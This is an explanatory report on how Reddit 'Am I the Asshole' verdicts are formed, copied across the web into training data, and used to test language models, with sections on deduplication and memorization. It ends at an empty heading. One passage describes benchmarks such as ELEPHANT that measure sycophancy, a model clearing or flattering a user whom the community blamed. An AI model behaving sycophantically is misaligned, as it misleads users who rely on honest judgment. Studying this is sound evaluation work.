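# Viral Reddit moral dilemmas in the media and in language model evaluations

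## How Am I the Asshole verdicts are made and used to test language models

Am I the Asshole (AITA) is a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and strangers judge who was at fault. Researchers use its posts to test language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because each post pairs a realistic story with a public verdict. News sites, podcasts and video channels also retell the most popular posts, so a model's training data may already include a story and its verdict long before a researcher uses that story as a test question.

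Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started the forum in June 2013 after a dispute over an office thermostat. Reagle (2025) recounts in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit* that Beaulac first tried r/AskReddit, a general question forum, but its moderators kept rejecting his question. Membership stayed in the tens of thousands for about four years. The forum began growing rapidly around Thanksgiving 2018, according to The Ringer (2020), reached 1 million subscribers by July 2019 and gained a second million in less than a year. Reagle gives 15.5 million members in late 2024 and notes that Reddit reported in 2022 that AITA was its most-viewed community. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, report 2.8 million weekly visitors in August 2026.

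### From post to verdict

Take an invented post that goes up at nine on a Tuesday evening under the title "AITA for repainting my flatmate's bicycle?"

> My flatmate's rusty green bicycle had been in our hallway for four months. For his birthday I sanded it down and painted it yellow. It turns out the bicycle belonged to his late grandfather, and the green paint was original. He hasn't spoken to me since. AITA?

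The post meets the forum's main requirements. The title begins with "AITA" (the alternative is "WIBTA", "Would I be the asshole", for something the poster has yet to do), the story concerns a conflict between people, and it is clear why the poster might be in the wrong. A bot immediately pins a comment with links to the voting rules at the top of the thread, as Goglia and Vega (2024), in *Structure and dynamics of growing networks of Reddit threads*, describe. Readers who want to vote then reply directly to the post and include exactly one of five tags:

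- YTA ("you're the asshole"): the poster is at fault.
- NTA ("not the asshole"): the poster is not at fault, and the other party is.
- ESH ("everyone sucks here"): everyone is at fault.
- NAH ("no assholes here"): no one is at fault.
- INFO: the story leaves out something a judge would need.

Other readers vote the post and the comments up or down, and the score of each is its upvotes minus its downvotes. A tag in a reply to another comment doesn't affect the outcome. Voting stays open for 18 hours, so a second bot labels the bicycle post at three on Wednesday afternoon. Reddit calls this label "flair", and on AITA the flair is the community's verdict. The moderators use the account Judgement_Bot_AITA for this kind of work, according to *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024).

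Accounts differ on how the bot picks the label. Reagle writes that it "tallies the comments", and Goglia and Vega describe one judgment gaining the majority of agreements; both sound like a head count. The Ringer reports that the bot calculates a consensus, after 24 hours instead of 18. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues, 2022) gives the most specific description, in which the bot goes through all the comments and takes the tag of the one with the highest score. It refers readers to the forum's FAQ for the full process. *The blame game* (2023), a study of how the forum assigns blame, gives the same rule, and so does WHYY's *What’s fueling the rise of AITA*, a radio report for which Beaulac gave an interview. The research papers are good enough evidence that the verdict is the tag of a single comment.

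The bot's verdict can differ from the majority's. For example, 300 readers might vote on the bicycle post, 160 for NTA and 140 for YTA, while the highest-scored comment reads "YTA. It wasn't yours to paint." The bot would label the post YTA even though most voters chose NTA.

Not all researchers use the flair the bot assigns. Chen and colleagues use the majority of tagged comments, so the bicycle post would count as "not at fault" in their data. *The blame game* uses the flair and keeps only YTA and NTA posts. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) also uses the flair, but counts ESH as YTA and NAH as NTA, and excludes INFO posts. Two papers that report a model's agreement with "the community" can therefore use different verdicts for the same post.

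### What a verdict measures

The eventual top comment appears an average of 14.5 minutes after the post, according to *amitheasshole flairs*, a page of statistics from the forum's bot for November 2022 to April 2023. Most later readers can therefore see the winning comment before they vote, and there is some evidence that this kind of exposure influences people. Chen and colleagues had 2,159 participants judge AITA dilemmas before and after seeing how forum users had split. Participants changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, against 5.3% in a control group that saw nothing about other people's views. That was a survey experiment, and the effect in a live thread may differ. In *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025) compared comments from before and after the verdict became public in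 more than 6,000 threads. Later commenters kept the verdict's general direction, positive or negative, but drifted away from the exact label and voted less. Counting every tag in an old thread therefore mixes votes from before and after the announcement.

The subreddit's users also appear to be mostly young, white and North American. More than 15,000 of them answered a 2019 survey for VICE's *On Reddit’s ‘Am I the Asshole?’ This Is Who Decides*; 77% were between 18 and 34, over 68% lived in North America and over 80% were white. The figures are rough because respondents chose to take part, but they are reason enough to treat a verdict as one community's opinion rather than the correct answer to a moral question.

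That opinion usually favours the poster. In the bot's figures, 72% of verdicts were NTA, 16% YTA, 5% NAH and 4% ESH. Among the high-scoring threads that Goglia and Vega collected in 2023, 80% were NTA. One plausible reason is that the judges hear only the poster's side. The psychologist Peter Ditto told VICE that observers who get the same information as the person who acted tend to come to share that person's view.

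### Two ways to test a model

The simpler use of AITA is to measure how often a model agrees with the community. A researcher gives the model a post without its label, asks for a verdict and compares it with the community's. The agreement rate is the share of posts on which the two verdicts match.

*Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested seven models on 10,826 posts. The models, which included GPT-4, Claude Haiku and Llama 2 7B, are all now several generations old. Each received the full story and the forum's own definitions of the five verdicts, and had to return one verdict with a paragraph of reasons. The researchers repeated the procedure three times per model (twice for GPT-4, because of the cost) to see whether the answers were stable. Each model was fairly consistent across runs, but the models agreed little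 with one another. In one post, a woman had refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her socially anxious sister. Redditors judged her YTA. Two models returned the same verdict, two returned NTA, two returned NAH and one returned ESH. The seven models' pooled verdicts still came close to the Redditors' consensus.

An agreement rate means little without a baseline. A program that always answered "NTA" would have matched 72% of the verdicts in the bot's figures. With the verdicts merged into two categories, and INFO posts and manually labelled posts excluded, it would have matched about 79%.

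The other use is to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with or flatter the user. Researchers select posts where the community blamed the poster and count how often the model clears the poster instead. ELEPHANT, a 2025 benchmark of social sycophancy, uses AITA posts in this way. The program that always prints "NTA" would fail every item, so the test catches a habit that raises the agreement rate. But the test depends heavily on the label. If a model clears the poster in the bicycle case, the test records sycophancy, even though 160 of the 300 voters also cleared the poster.

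Researchers have also built tests that don't need community verdicts for their main result. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* presents each post in four versions, varying the genders of the poster and the other party, and checks whether the model's answer changes. GPT-5 mini's answer changed on 2,300 of 11,265 posts. The paper uses the forum's verdicts to describe these posts. The community had blamed the poster in 32.8% of them, compared with 16.6% of the posts where the model's answer stayed the same.

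### What a model might remember

All of these tests are meant to measure how a model judges a story. Memory can interfere with this measurement, and four terms are needed to explain how.

Pretraining data is the large body of text, much of it from the web, from which a language model first learns to predict the next piece of text. Contamination is the presence of test items, or their answers, in that data. Memorization is a model's ability to reproduce specific text or facts because they were in its training data. Contamination does not guarantee memorization, since a model can be trained on a document once and retain nothing specific from it. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data includes little or no material.

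Researchers can try to avoid testing a model on posts from its training data by using only posts written after its training cutoff. Sachdeva and van Nuenen used posts from October 2022 to March 2023 because, to the best of their knowledge, these were the newest available posts outside the models' training data, though not every developer had published the relevant dates. A model trained in 2026 may well have seen all of those posts, so a researcher who reuses the set on that model can no longer rely on their dates for protection.

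For the bicycle post, "the model remembers it" could mean any of these:

- **The wording.** Given "My flatmate's rusty green bicycle had stood in", the model continues with "our hallway for four months".
- **The gist.** The model cannot reproduce the sentences, but it has retained the story of a birthday surprise that ruined an heirloom, and would connect a retelling in other words with that story.
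- **The verdict.** The model has an association between this story and YTA.

A model can learn a post's wording and its verdict separately, partly because the forum adds the verdict 18 hours after the story is posted and the reasons for it are in the comments. A model that saw only the post's text could learn the wording but nothing about the verdict. A model that saw a short news item, under a headline about a man blamed for painting his flatmate's heirloom, could learn the gist and the verdict without seeing any of the original sentences.

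Of the things a model may have memorized about a post, only the verdict directly supplies the answer to a test question. A model that recalls the verdict repeats the community's answer instead of judging the story afresh, but the output looks the same either way, with "YTA" and perhaps a paragraph of sensible reasons. A correct answer is poor evidence of recall because most posts are judged NTA, so guessing NTA is usually right. A model may also be able to recite a post word for word without having memorized the verdict.

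### The claim as a chain

The worry about popular posts combines three claims:

1. People copy popular posts more often than obscure ones.
2. Models remember posts with many copies better than posts with few.
3. Some test sets favour popular posts.

Each of these claims needs separate evidence. If all of them hold, those test sets contain an unusually large share of stories whose verdicts a model may simply recall, and their scores will be a weaker measure of how it would judge a new conflict.

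It is plausible that people copy popular posts, since the forum's moderators warn posters before they submit that the media may report their story, and The Ringer found online publications covering the posts that went viral. Showing that copying rises with popularity would require counting copies of high-scoring and low-scoring posts, then checking how many of the copies reach the training data, since a podcast episode that nobody transcribes adds no text to it. Testing the claim about memory would require experiments on models, ideally ones that vary the number of copies and test for the verdict separately from the wording. Anyone can check whether test sets favour popular posts, because researchers publish how they chose their posts, and the scores of those posts can be compared with scores across the whole forum.

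## How popular posts are copied across the web and enter training text

A republication is any retelling of a post outside its original thread, on Reddit or elsewhere, with or without the author's consent. A verbatim copy repeats the post's wording, while a rewritten copy tells the same story in other words. Many republications combine the two. A viral post is one that has a very high score and has been republished.

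Newspaper columnists such as Ann Landers had some control over the syndication of their columns and earned money from it. Reagle notes that AITA's posters, commenters and moderators have no such control or income, and that posters sometimes object when their stories appear elsewhere.

### Copies within Reddit

Some of the most complete copies are on Reddit itself. r/BestofRedditorUpdates had 1.6 million members in December 2024 (all of Reagle's audience figures below are from that month). Its contributors look for posts that were later updated by the original poster, and combine each post, its comments and the updates into a single narrative. They compile about ten stories a day, and AITA is one of their five main sources.

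A compilation of someone's posts can include the verdict even if nobody copies the flair. The Ringer describes a mother who punished her daughter for refusing to spend time with an aunt. Forum users blamed the mother, and by her fourth update she wrote that she fully accepted she was the asshole. A page compiling those posts would therefore contain both the story and the verdict.

The same story can also appear in several compilation forums. r/BORUpdates (121,000 members) split from r/BestofRedditorUpdates in June 2023, during a protest against Reddit's new charges for access to its data. r/BestofRedditorUpdates makes contributors wait seven days before they relay a story from another subreddit, but r/BORUpdates has no such rule. One contributor told Reagle that readers complain about repeats when they have already seen a story on the other forum. A smaller forum for happy endings, r/bestofpositiveupdates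 (41,000 members), has drawn complaints of plagiarism because some people copy and paste update stories into it.

Other forums filter AITA posts instead of compiling them. A bot fills r/AITAFiltered (133,000 members) with threads in which no verdict won more than 70% of the votes. Members of r/AmITheDevil pick out posters who they think behaved terribly, while those of r/AmITheAngel are more likely to call out fakes. A forum that only links to a thread doesn't copy the post, but commenters may retell the story and judge it again. Most AITA verdicts clear the poster, so r/AITAFiltered and r/AmITheDevil probably draw disproportionate attention to divided and blameworthy cases.

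### Social media accounts, news sites and lists

Some accounts on X (formerly Twitter) repost selected stories, and their followers reply with their own verdicts. One of them, @AITA_reddit, had 420,000 followers in October 2020, according to The Ringer. By December 2024 two such accounts had around half a million each, though one stopped growing after Elon Musk bought the platform, according to Reagle. *Am I The A–hole?*, a September 2024 New Daily article by two writing academics, also reports many spin-off pages on Facebook. Some people repost screenshots, which add text to a training set only if someone extracts the words from the image.

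News sites usually quote much of the post, paraphrase the rest and add comments from the thread. Castello reported in *Reddit's Am I the Asshole forum has become a hotbed* that outside media regularly wrote posts up this way. Some outlets also add an expert. In an article that also ran on a local newspaper's website, Fox News asked a psychologist about a teenager who had changed seats to get away from a larger passenger. Fox News did the same in another article, about a man whom an airline had removed from a flight after his comments offended a larger passenger and the staff. A reporter who writes a post up before voting closes can quote early comments but can't report the final verdict.

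Sites such as BuzzFeed and Bored Panda publish listicles that put many posts on one page. They may copy a post in full, show a screenshot of it, or summarize it in a sentence or two. A headline can reveal the verdict on every story, for example if it describes the list as twenty people who had no idea they were in the wrong.

A copy may also carry a different judgment from the original thread. The Daily Dot's *Reddit cakegate proved how skewed discourse is on the internet* describes the reaction to a 2026 post from an offshoot of AITA. A man had asked for an all-chocolate birthday cake, and his girlfriend made one with vanilla icing. He thought the Reddit response was split about 50/50. A TikTok user then defended him in a video, and her commenters agreed, but people on X ridiculed it. Training text that included all of these pages would contain several different judgments of the same dispute.

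### Podcasts and narrated videos

Reagle names three large podcasts that retell Reddit stories: "TwoHotTakes", "Am I the A$$hole?" and "Reddit On Wiki". Each had hundreds of thousands of subscribers. Episodes often combine a story with a long discussion and the hosts' verdict. The TwoHotTakes forum had 591,000 members, and some had begun to post their own conflicts there.

On YouTube, Mark Narrations had 168,000 subscribers and 180 million views. The TikTok channel reddit.stories had 3.5 million followers and used a machine voice. Reagle found tutorials on making similar videos. A narrator who reads a post aloud produces a nearly verbatim copy. However, Michet writes in *The "genre" of too-strange-to-be-true drama stories on Reddit* that some videos change details to avoid detection, so a search for the original sentences may miss them.

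Posters' reports that their posts were copied are weak evidence. In a November talk, *Dear Internet, Am I the Asshole?*, Reagle (2025) described a woman who wrote that her husband had recognised her post in an episode of *Mark Narrations*. Reagle found no such episode, and one of the woman's posts had been tagged as a suspected fake.

### How editors choose posts

None of these outlets publishes a minimum score for coverage, and two descriptions of what gets picked up concern drama more than votes. The person behind @AITA_reddit told The Ringer that they liked "the sillier, more train wreck stuff". Gordon writes in *How ‘Am I the Asshole?’ became the internet’s most profound query* that the "juicier" posts became material for blogs and cable news, and that late-night shows asked guests to discuss them on YouTube.

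Editors have to choose from about 850 threads a day by Gordon's count, or close to 1,000 by The New Daily's. Even if all ten of r/BestofRedditorUpdates' daily stories came from AITA, they would make up only about 1% of AITA's posts. The forum's front page makes choosing easier because Reddit's ranking puts popular posts there. Moderators told Gordon that the front page also tends to have the "get out your popcorn" stories, and that readers who want more ordinary conflicts should sort by new.

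News articles also tend to mention how popular a post was. The Fox News story about the teenager cites 8,500 reactions and some 2,100 comments. Such figures show that journalists cover popular posts, but not how much a high score raises the chance of coverage.

Media coverage can also raise a post's score by sending new readers to the thread. Gordon describes Danny Vega, a freelance producer who discovered AITA through a Fox News article about a man who charged his seatmate $150. A few months later, Vega launched an AITA podcast.

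### One post and its copies

In the post behind that article, written in late February 2019, a man described a five-hour flight beside an obese passenger who took up about a third of his seat. A flight attendant said the passenger would have to take a later flight unless someone agreed to share their space. The man offered to do so for $150, and the passenger paid in cash.

The Scottish Sun tweeted its version on 2 March. Two days later, Coffey (2019) retold the story for The Independent in *Passenger charges obese flyer £110 for taking up some of his seat* and quoted most of the post, which by then had 17,000 upvotes and more than 1,500 comments. Temblador (2019) took the story from the Mirror for the travel site TravelPulse in *Passenger Charges Obese Seatmate $150 For Taking Up Some of His Seat*, and The Jet Set reposted that article.

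Fox News quoted the post and several comments. Three local Fox stations (Fox 7 Austin, Fox 29 and Fox 32 Chicago) reprinted its text under the headline *Passenger sparks online debate after charging overweight traveler $150*. The travel-deals blog Danny the Deal Guru followed the Fox wording closely in *Obese Passenger Had to Pay $150 For Seeping Into Next Seat*.

The motoring site The Drive also ran the story, as *Airline Passenger ‘Charges’ Obese Man $150 to Sit Next to Him*, and so did the news site NTD. In Australia, Traveller published it as *US plane passenger charges obese man $212*, with the price in Australian dollars, and the NZ Herald ran it in New Zealand. The travel blogs Live and Let's Fly and View from the Wing also covered it, the latter in *Passenger Charges Obese Seatmate $150 for Taking Up Too Much Space*. The story appeared again almost five years after the flight, in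 YourTango's *Man Forces 'Obese' Plane Passenger Seated Next To Him To Pay Him* (2023).

| Outlet | Date | Type of copy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temblador, TravelPulse | 4 March 2019 | Short excerpts, via the Mirror | No label; users condemned him |
| The Jet Set | Undated | Repost of TravelPulse | As TravelPulse |
| Coffey, The Independent | 4 March 2019 | Most of the post, lightly edited | No label; quotes both sides |
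| The Drive | About 5 March 2019 | Long excerpts, comments | No label; slight majority blamed him |
| NTD | March 2019 | Excerpts, many comments | No label; quotes both sides |
| Fox News | Undated | Long excerpts, comments | No label; users called him an asshole, but many agreed with him |
| Fox 7 Austin | Undated | Reprint of Fox News | As Fox News |
| Fox 29 | Undated | Reprint of Fox News | As Fox News |
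| Fox 32 Chicago | Undated | Reprint of Fox News | As Fox News |
| Danny the Deal Guru | Undated | Excerpts, close to Fox News | Opinion split |
| Traveller | Undated | Long excerpts, comments | No label; opinion split |
| NZ Herald | Undated | Excerpts, comments | Many found him unfair |
| Live and Let's Fly | Undated | Bullet-point retelling with quotations | No label |
| View from the Wing | Undated | Excerpts and the blogger's opinion | No label; blogger leans his way |
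| YourTango | 22 December 2023 | Excerpts, comments | No label; writer blames him |

The table lists 15 republications. The Scottish Sun and the Mirror bring the total to 17. A listing on the flight-tracking site FlightAware, *Passenger Charges Obese Passenger $150 For Sitting Next To Him*, links to an 18th on the aviation site Simple Flying. Eighteen is a minimum because a web search misses deleted pages, most videos and much of social media.

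Several of the 18 retellings share text or draw on one another. Five share the Fox News text or wording, and three more form a chain from the Mirror through TravelPulse to The Jet Set. At least 11 of the pages contain the poster's offer, "Look, I'll put up with this if you give me $150". Even direct quotations vary a little. The Independent tidied the poster's grammar and added a price in pounds, and Traveller converted the sum to Australian dollars, so software that removes only exact duplicates would keep both versions.

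News coverage repeated the story more reliably than the verdict. The Drive reported that the top comment, with 11,000 upvotes, accused the poster of in effect blackmailing a stranger for being fat. At least four other outlets quoted that comment, but without a YTA tag. There may have been no label to report, because The Ringer dates the bot that assigns verdicts to about autumn 2019, months after this post. If the highest-scored comment had decided the verdict, it would presumably have been YTA.

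Someone who read only the coverage could conclude that the forum leaned against the poster, but would also find plenty of support for him. Most of the View from the Wing readers who judged the bargain thought it fair. A model trained on copies of this post therefore has many chances to learn the story but gets a weaker, mixed signal about the verdict. One case can't show how typical that is, especially since later posts, unlike this one, have a label that a journalist can quote.

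### Reddit's own text

Posts enter training data most directly through the original thread. Reddit was unusually open for most of its history, and volunteers archived it. A 2021 survey counted 727 research reports, and much of their data came from Pushshift, the best-known archive. In 2023 Reddit restricted access to its API, the interface through which other programs read the site, and began charging for it. Pushshift closed and later reopened for moderators only, but older copies still circulate. Reagle downloaded the posts of forty advice forums from a file-sharing site for academic data, in many cases from the first post up to 2023.

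Preparing Reddit data for training can separate a story from its verdict. The builders of Dolma, an open training corpus that the Allen Institute for AI described in a 2024 paper, took Reddit data from Pushshift and treated every post and comment as a separate document. They also dropped comments with fewer than 3 votes or under 500 characters. The invented bicycle post from the previous section might be long enough to be kept if its author had told the story in full, but the comment that decided its verdict, "YTA. It wasn't yours to paint.", would be dropped because it is too short. A long comment explaining why the poster was wrong could stay in, but as a document without the story.

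A news article or update compilation puts the story and the reaction to it on one page. A model may therefore learn the verdict more easily from a copy than from the original thread, depending on how the developer processes the two sources.

### The 3-karma rule

OpenAI used Reddit links to build WebText, the training set for its 2019 model GPT-2. According to the GPT-2 paper, the researchers collected every link from Reddit to an outside page if the submission had received at least 3 karma, Reddit's term for net upvotes. They then downloaded the linked pages and extracted the text. They treated the votes as an easily available sign that people had found a page interesting or useful. About 45 million links yielded just over 8 million documents after cleaning and the removal of repeated text.

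The rule for GPT-2's training text collected pages that Reddit users linked to, not the Reddit posts themselves. A normal AITA post is plain text with no outside link, so the rule would not collect it. It could collect Coffey's article about the plane seat if somebody shared the article on Reddit and the link gained at least 3 karma. That threshold is very low compared with the original post's 17,000 upvotes.

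WebText contains no links from after December 2017, about a year before AITA began its rapid growth, so it can't include the plane-seat coverage. OpenAI collected links over a longer period for GPT-3, its 2020 model. GPT-3's training made about 2.9 passes on average through this enlarged collection and less than one through a much larger general web crawl, so it used pages that Reddit users had approved more often than typical web pages.

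### News pages and video transcripts

Most news copies can enter training data without going through Reddit. A crawler is a program that follows links and downloads the pages it finds. The non-profit Common Crawl publishes the results of its crawls, and many developers build training sets from them. A crawler that reached all 15 pages in the table would collect the plane-seat story 15 times, perhaps along with readers' comments on the blogs. Filtering and deduplication then determine how many of those copies a model is trained on.

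Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to collect their pages. A Reuters Institute study found that 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023, and 24% were blocking Google's AI crawler. But blocking doesn't remove pages that a crawler has already collected, and it doesn't affect this story's many reprints on other sites. If TravelPulse blocked every crawler, The Jet Set's copy would still be available.

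Narrated stories can become training text through captions or speech recognition, and a transcript of a machine-voiced reading could be almost identical to the original post. The Pile, an open corpus that the research group EleutherAI released in 2020, includes YouTube subtitles. The New York Times reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube video to help train GPT-4. Both are examples of developers using text from video, but neither establishes that any particular AITA narration reached a model.

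### Licences, lawsuits and blocking in 2026

Since 2024 some developers have paid for Reddit's text. Reagle reports that before its stock market launch that March, Reddit disclosed licensing deals worth $203 million over two to three years, including $60 million from Google. OpenAI also has a licence. The Straits Times' *Reddit suffers record stock rout on dearth of new AI deals* reported that Reddit announced no new deals with its results on 30 July 2026, although talks were continuing. Reddit's shares fell 21% the next day.

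Licensing is a small part of Reddit's income. In the third quarter of 2026, Reddit earned $847 million from advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*) out of $895 million in total revenue (*Reddit-Aktie bricht ein*, 2026). All other sources, including licensing, brought in about $48 million.

The arrangement with Google may not last. The Indian Express' *‘AI Overviews yet to make positive impact’* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Reddit was looking to end the $60 million licence. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says that Google crawls the site as heavily as ever but that its AI search mode sends no visitors back. *Reddit-Aktie bricht ein* reports that Reddit now plans to put most of its content behind a login, partly to protect its data, and is starting with a test in selected markets outside the United States. A login would make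 new threads harder to crawl without permission, but it wouldn't affect copies on other sites.

Reddit is also suing companies that it accuses of taking its text without a licence. Its 2025 suit against Anthropic alleges that the company scraped the site to train Claude and continued after Reddit said it lacked permission. In September 2026 a San Francisco judge largely rejected Anthropic's attempt to have the case dismissed (Berg, 2026, *Anthropic Can't Shake Reddit's AI Content-Scraping Suit*). Reddit's claims for breach of contract, interference with contract and unfair competition can proceed, and it may amend its claims for unjust enrichment and trespass to chattels (interference with property) (National Law Review, 2026, *Terms of Service Just Got Teeth*). The judge has not decided whether Anthropic is liable.

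Reports conflict on which court has Reddit's scraping case against Anthropic. National Law Review cites a federal docket. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* that Judge Trina Thompson ruled against keeping the claims in federal court. The state court seems more likely, because Anthropic's failed motion was a demurrer, which is part of California state procedure.

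A federal judge in Manhattan largely declined to dismiss Reddit's suit against SerpApi (Weld, 2026, *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*). Reddit accuses SerpApi of scraping its content to sell to Perplexity, an AI search company, for training.

News publishers are in a similar dispute with Google. The Indian Express reports that The Economist, Reuters, Politico and USA Today were also looking to cut ties, and that publishers couldn't appear in ordinary search results without also letting Google use their pages in its AI answers. Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, has tried to change its default robots.txt settings, partly to put pressure on Google. Other publishers have made deals. TheWrap's *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* describes an October 2026 agreement that pays CNN for using its journalism in AI products, but CNN did not say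 whether it covers training. Such use doesn't necessarily involve training, because a search tool can look up an article while answering a question without having been pretrained on it.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check which of these routes a given post took. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld details of how it built its dataset, and other large developers usually describe their data in broad categories such as public web pages and licensed material. In a template published in July 2025, the European Commission asks developers of general-purpose models to list the largest web domains they scraped. Such a list could show that a developer had scraped Reddit or The Independent, but not whether the plane-seat story was in the final training set, or how many times it appeared. Open corpora such as Dolma and The Pile are the exception, because anyone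 can search them for a post and count the copies.

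## How repeated and rewritten copies lead a model to remember a verdict

A story that appears on twenty web pages may appear fewer than twenty times in a model's training data, because most developers first remove repeated text, a step called deduplication. How much they remove depends on what they count as a repeat. The common methods remove most plain reposts but keep most news rewrites, which often describe how readers judged the poster.

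### What deduplication removes

The simplest method for removing duplicates is exact matching. The builders of Dolma removed documents and paragraphs that exactly matched others in the corpus, according to *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024). This check misses a copy that differs by a single comma. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) used a finer method that searches the whole training set for repeated strings of at least 50 tokens and removes them. A token is a word or part of a word, and 50 tokens are roughly 35 to 40 words of everyday English. This method can find a long quotation inside an article, but only if the journalist didn't change the wording.

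Near-duplicate matching tolerates small edits. A program splits each document into overlapping sequences of words and measures how many sequences two documents share. The usual measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that occur in both documents divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Identical documents have a similarity of 1, and documents with no sequence in common have a similarity of 0. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) describes how this measure was used for SlimPajama, an open training corpus of 627 billion tokens. Its builders compared 13-grams, which the example below treats as sequences of 13 words, and removed documents with a similarity above 0.8, which cut the data by almost half.

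The invented bicycle post shows what such a threshold does. It has 47 words, so it contains 45 sequences of three words (words 1 to 3, 2 to 4 and so on) and 35 sequences of 13 words. Suppose a news site rewrites it like this:

> Redditors have called a man an asshole for repainting his flatmate's old bicycle as a birthday surprise. He sanded it down and painted it yellow, then learned that it had belonged to the flatmate's late grandfather and that the green paint was original.

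The rewrite has 42 three-word sequences, and nine of them are also in the post, including "painted it yellow" and "the green paint". Together the two texts contain 45 + 42 − 9 = 78 different sequences, so their similarity is 9/78, or 0.12. The longest run of words they share, "sanded it down and painted it yellow", has seven words, so their similarity on 13-word sequences is zero.

| Copy of the bicycle post | Similarity, 3-word sequences | Similarity, 13-word sequences | Result at a threshold of 0.8 |
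|---|---|---|---|
| Repost with "Verdict: YTA" added at the end | 45/47 = 0.96 | 35/37 = 0.95 | Counts as a duplicate |
| Narration that changes "yellow" to "orange" | 42/48 = 0.88 | 22/48 = 0.46 | Duplicate on 3-word sequences only |
| 200-word article that quotes the whole post | 45/198 = 0.23 | 35/188 = 0.19 | Survives |
| News rewrite | 9/78 = 0.12 | 0 | Survives |

The article that quotes the whole post survives because the comparison covers entire documents, and most of the article is new text. A search for repeated 50-token strings would catch the quotation, since the post is about 60 tokens long, but would miss the rewrite.

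Longer posts can be edited only slightly more before they fall below the similarity threshold. A 400-word post has 388 sequences of 13 words, and changing one word alters up to 13 of them. Four well-spaced changes would reduce the similarity to 336/440, or 0.76, which is under the threshold. A narrator who changes a few details to avoid detection could easily make that many edits.

The repost in the table contains the verdict, but the original text does not. A developer who keeps only one of them might discard the verdict, depending on which document the program happens to select.

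Comparing every pair of documents in a web-sized collection would take far too long, so developers usually estimate the similarity with a method called MinHash:

1. A hash function converts each word sequence into a number that is effectively random but always the same for that sequence.
2. For each document, the program keeps only the smallest number.
3. The program repeats this with many different hash functions, which gives each document a short list of minimums.
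4. The share of positions where two lists agree is an estimate of the documents' Jaccard similarity.

The estimate works because every distinct sequence in the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest number. The documents' minimums match only if the sequence with the smallest number is in both, and the probability of this is their Jaccard similarity. With 100 hash functions and three-word sequences, the repost would match the original in about 96 positions and the news rewrite would match it in about 12. The program then checks in detail only the documents whose lists partly match.

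Researchers have also proposed semantic deduplication, which uses another model to find and remove documents with very similar meanings. This could catch the bicycle rewrite, but a strict setting might also wrongly remove a different story about a flatmate and a bicycle.

### How memory grows with exact copies

The standard evidence on repetition comes from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), which tested GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models had trained on The Pile, so the researchers could count how often each passage occurred in the training data. They grouped passages by number of copies, from 2 to about 900, with 1,000 passages of each length in each group. They gave the model all of a passage except its last 50 tokens, and counted the passage as memorized only if the model's most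 likely continuation matched those tokens exactly.

Memorization rose log-linearly with the number of copies, so going from 5 copies to 50 adds about as many percentage points as going from 50 to 500. GPT-Neo rarely reproduced text that it had seen only a few times, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model, given 150 tokens of context, completed 53.6% of the passages that occurred 100 times.

Good guessing explains only a minority of GPT-Neo's correct completions. A GPT-Neo model trained on The Pile completed 40% of the test passages, while GPT-2, a model of similar size that was not trained on The Pile, completed about 6%. The passages GPT-2 got right were mostly predictable, such as number sequences and common phrases.

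Memorization also increased with model size and prompt length. A tenfold increase in size raised it by 19 percentage points in this sample, which deliberately over-represented repeated text. The largest model completed 33% of passages after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450. A whole AITA post is several hundred tokens long, so a prompt that includes one gives the model plenty of text to recognise the story from.

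Arnold (2025), in *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension*, found the same log-linear rise on passages of 150 tokens, but this is limited confirmation because the study reused the GPT-Neo models and the earlier sample from The Pile. Arnold's new variable was the complexity of the text, estimated from how another model represents it. A privacy policy had a low value (2.08), while a description of hippos and a small town on a bay had a high one (9.07). Models memorized complex text less often than simple text when there were fewer than 10 copies, but the difference almost disappeared at 100 to 1,000 copies. A personal story is probably closer in complexity to the hippo passage than to the privacy policy, so results for boilerplate may overstate how well a model remembers a post with only a few copies.

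Memorization depends on the text and the way the model learns, as well as the number of copies. Carlini and colleagues also tested T5, which learns to fill gaps in a text instead of continuing it. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorized only 3.5% of sequences repeated 100 times. T5 also memorized a larger share of sequences with 138 to 158 copies than of those with 159 to 196, apparently because many in the first group were mostly blank space.

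Deduplication does reduce memorization, although estimates of the reduction vary widely:

- Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on the same web corpus with and without repeated 50-token strings. For sequences that originally had fewer than 35 copies, deduplication cut the share memorized from 3.6% to 1.2%. It did not help for sequences with more than about 100 copies, perhaps because many slightly different versions had slipped through.
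- *Merlin* (2026) summarizes the results of Lee and colleagues as a roughly tenfold fall in verbatim memorization.
- In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023), deduplication reduced memorization only slightly in a family of models called Pythia. Those models went through the deduplicated data one and a half times, which may have offset some of the benefit.

The studies used different models and measures, so their figures are not directly comparable. For viral posts, the most relevant result is the failure above 100 copies. A story with that many copies probably also has many edited versions, which deduplication tends to miss.

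### What altered copies add

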